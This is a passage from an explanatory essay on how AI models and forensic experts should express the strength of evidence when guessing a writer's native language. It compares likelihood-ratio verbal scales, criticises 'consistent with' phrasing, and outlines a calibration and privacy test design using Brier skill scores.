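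### Scales for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists have tried to standardise their wording. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends that experts report either a likelihood ratio or a phrase that stands for a range of ratios, or both. Nearly sixty laboratories were working towards this approach, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

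Other institutions have since proposed their own scales. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) describes one from Lausanne, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives one for England and Wales. The table shows each scale's wording for evidence that favours one hypothesis over another.

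| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | Marquis and colleagues | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | weak support, or slightly more probable | weak or limited support | slightly more probable (no help below about 3) |
| 10–100 | moderate support, or more probable | moderate support | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | moderately strong support, or appreciably more probable | strong support | much more probable |
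| 1,000–10,000 | strong support, or much more probable | very strong support | very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | very strong support, or far more probable | extremely strong support | – |
| Over 1,000,000 | extremely strong support, or exceedingly more probable | extremely strong support | – |

Even experts' words are ambiguous unless readers know which scale they come from. "Strong support" starts at a likelihood ratio of 100 in Lausanne but 1,000 on the ENFSI scale. The threshold for "much more probable" also differs by a factor of ten between ENFSI and the English regulator. The regulator warns against converting such words back into numbers.

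Confidence ratings from 1 to 5 have a similar problem. When Li and colleagues prepared training data for their profiling model, they adjusted the ratings so that each level covered about a fifth of the cases. A 5 therefore meant "among the most confident guesses" and didn't correspond to a fixed probability of being correct.

Marquis and colleagues describe a "weak evidence effect", in which lay readers who are told that findings give "weak support" for one side can conclude that the findings favour the other. They suggest stating the direction of the evidence in one sentence and its strength in another, and putting the number beside the verbal description.

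These scales also describe only the strength of the evidence, and evidence can support a conclusion that is still unlikely. In the electricity example, 5% of Russian speakers would leave out that many articles, compared with about 0.23% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is about 21, which ENFSI would call "moderate support" for a Russian speaker, yet the chance that the writer is a Russian speaker is only 10%. Both descriptions are correct, but a user who sees only "moderate support" will probably assume the chance is well above 10%.

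Forensic experts leave it to the court to work out a final probability from the evidence. Marquis and colleagues would help the court by showing how the same evidence changes different starting probabilities. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 10% to about 50%, 50% to about 90%, and 90% to about 99%. A chatbot's user has no judge to work out the final probability, so the model should give one and state which population it is based on.

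### "Consistent with"

The poor reply about the troll called the missing articles "consistent with" a Russian speaker. That is true, but it only means a Russian speaker could have written the comment. In the example, a Polish speaker is just as likely to leave out that many articles, so the likelihood ratio between Russian and Polish is 1 and the missing articles don't help to choose between them.

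ENFSI classes "consistent with" statements as explanations that people come up with after seeing the findings, and doesn't accept them as an evaluation of the evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to avoid the phrase when a suspect has offered no alternative account, because the findings may fit another account equally well.

*Science and 'Consistent with' Evidence* discusses the case of Guy Paul Morin, a Canadian whom a jury wrongly convicted of murder after hearing evidence about hairs and fibres. A public inquiry later concluded that the terms "match" and "consistent with" had contributed to misunderstanding of that evidence.

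When the evidence fits several native languages, a model can name the alternatives. For example, it could say, "A Polish speaker is as likely to write this way as a Russian speaker, and either is much more likely to do so than a native English speaker." This takes longer to read, but readers can't mistake it for evidence of Russian in particular.

### Testing the answers

A developer could test a model's answers on comments by 2,000 consenting writers who report their own first languages. Half might be native English speakers. The rest should include speakers of languages not on any list, to see whether the model wrongly assigns them to a familiar category.

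These proportions would be unrealistic for most websites, but weights can correct that. If native speakers make up 50% of the test and 90% of the website, each of their comments counts 1.8 times. If Russian speakers make up 5% of the test and 0.5% of the website, each of their comments counts 0.1 times. The weighted results are realistic, and the test still includes enough Russian speakers to learn something about them.

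Measuring rare mistakes requires larger samples. Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English texts written by people to measure how often models mistake human writing for AI writing. Gemini 4 Carbon made one such mistake and the detector Pangram made none, which is too few mistakes to show which was better.

The model should see each comment in its original form, with a false cultural hint added, and after AI editing. Earlier experiments showed that these changes can greatly reduce accuracy, so the important question is whether the model's confidence falls too.

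The wording of the request should also vary. "What can you tell about this writer?" is neutral, while "Is this a Russian troll?" suggests an answer. The Forensic Science Regulator doesn't want experts to see irrelevant information, such as a suspect's previous convictions, because it could bias them. Chatbot users often reveal their suspicions, but a good model would give about the same probability whether or not they did.

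The developer should run each request several times, using a new conversation each time. In the exam study, Lee changed the order of the labels and analysed each session as a whole, because the three matches in a session depended on one another. Five replies about one comment aren't independent either, so the developer should average them before comparing writers.

Repeated runs are affordable. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether people or AI had written them. Testing 2,000 comments in three versions, with two questions and five runs each, would take 60,000 replies, or about $1,620 at that price.

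The developer should score the probabilities over all the possible languages, using Brier's original formula, and compare the result with a model that ignores the text and always states the base rates:

skill = 1 − B/B₀

Here B is the model's score and B₀ is the score from base rates alone. For the five language groups in the electricity example, B₀ is about 0.187. A model that scores 0.14 has a skill of 0.25. One that scores 0.25 has a skill of −0.34, so users would do better with the base rates alone.

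Evaluators need a rule for scoring vague answers before the test begins. Michael and colleagues had no rule for replies such as "maybe" and left out 54 of them. One option is to score "I can't tell" as if the model had stated the base rates, so that a model that declines to guess gets no credit for skill and no penalty.

The developer should count harmful disclosures separately from accuracy, because a correct name would raise an accuracy score. The developer could ask the model to name consenting writers, some familiar to it and some not, and count every name it gives, right or wrong. The count should also include descriptions that fit only one person in a small group, such as the staff of a hospital pharmacy. Refusals should look the same for familiar and unfamiliar writers. The test also needs harmless requests like the learner's, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would get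 a perfect score.

Finally, people should read the replies and estimate the chance that each claim is true. If a model assigns a claim a 60% chance and readers estimate 90%, the reply has failed, even if the model is well calibrated.

### Are hedged answers any use?

A website moderator can act on the better reply about the troll, even though it isn't a yes or a no. Suppose the moderator thinks that deleting a sincere comment is four times as bad as leaving up a troll's. Deleting the comment then makes sense only if the chance of a troll is above 80%. Even if every Russian speaker on the site were a troll, the chance that this comment came from a Russian troll would be about 10%, so the moderator should leave it up and look at the account. With the poor reply's estimate of 85%, the moderator would have deleted the comment.

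The objection to hedging is fair when the hedge is vague. "It could be Russian, but it's hard to be sure" would apply to almost any clumsy comment, so readers learn nothing from it. A reply can be short and specific: "I can't tell if it's a troll. If this is from a typical British site, there's about a 10% chance the writer is a Russian speaker."

Evidence suggests that many readers notice hedges. *U-Lens* (2026) summarises studies in which worded uncertainty changed people's trust, their reliance on a model and their performance on tasks. The effect depends on how uncertainty is shown. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI more often when they saw uncertainty for individual words or word pieces. When they saw it for relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on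 the AI's own uncertainty information instead. A reply should therefore suggest a specific check, such as looking at the account's history, rather than give readers only a percentage.

Some people will still drop the hedge when they repeat an answer, so a model can keep the claim itself modest. Without the word "probably", "Their first language probably has no articles" is still likely to be true and accuses nobody, while "Probably a Russian troll" becomes an accusation. No wording makes a name safe to repeat, so the reply about the hostile review doesn't name anyone.
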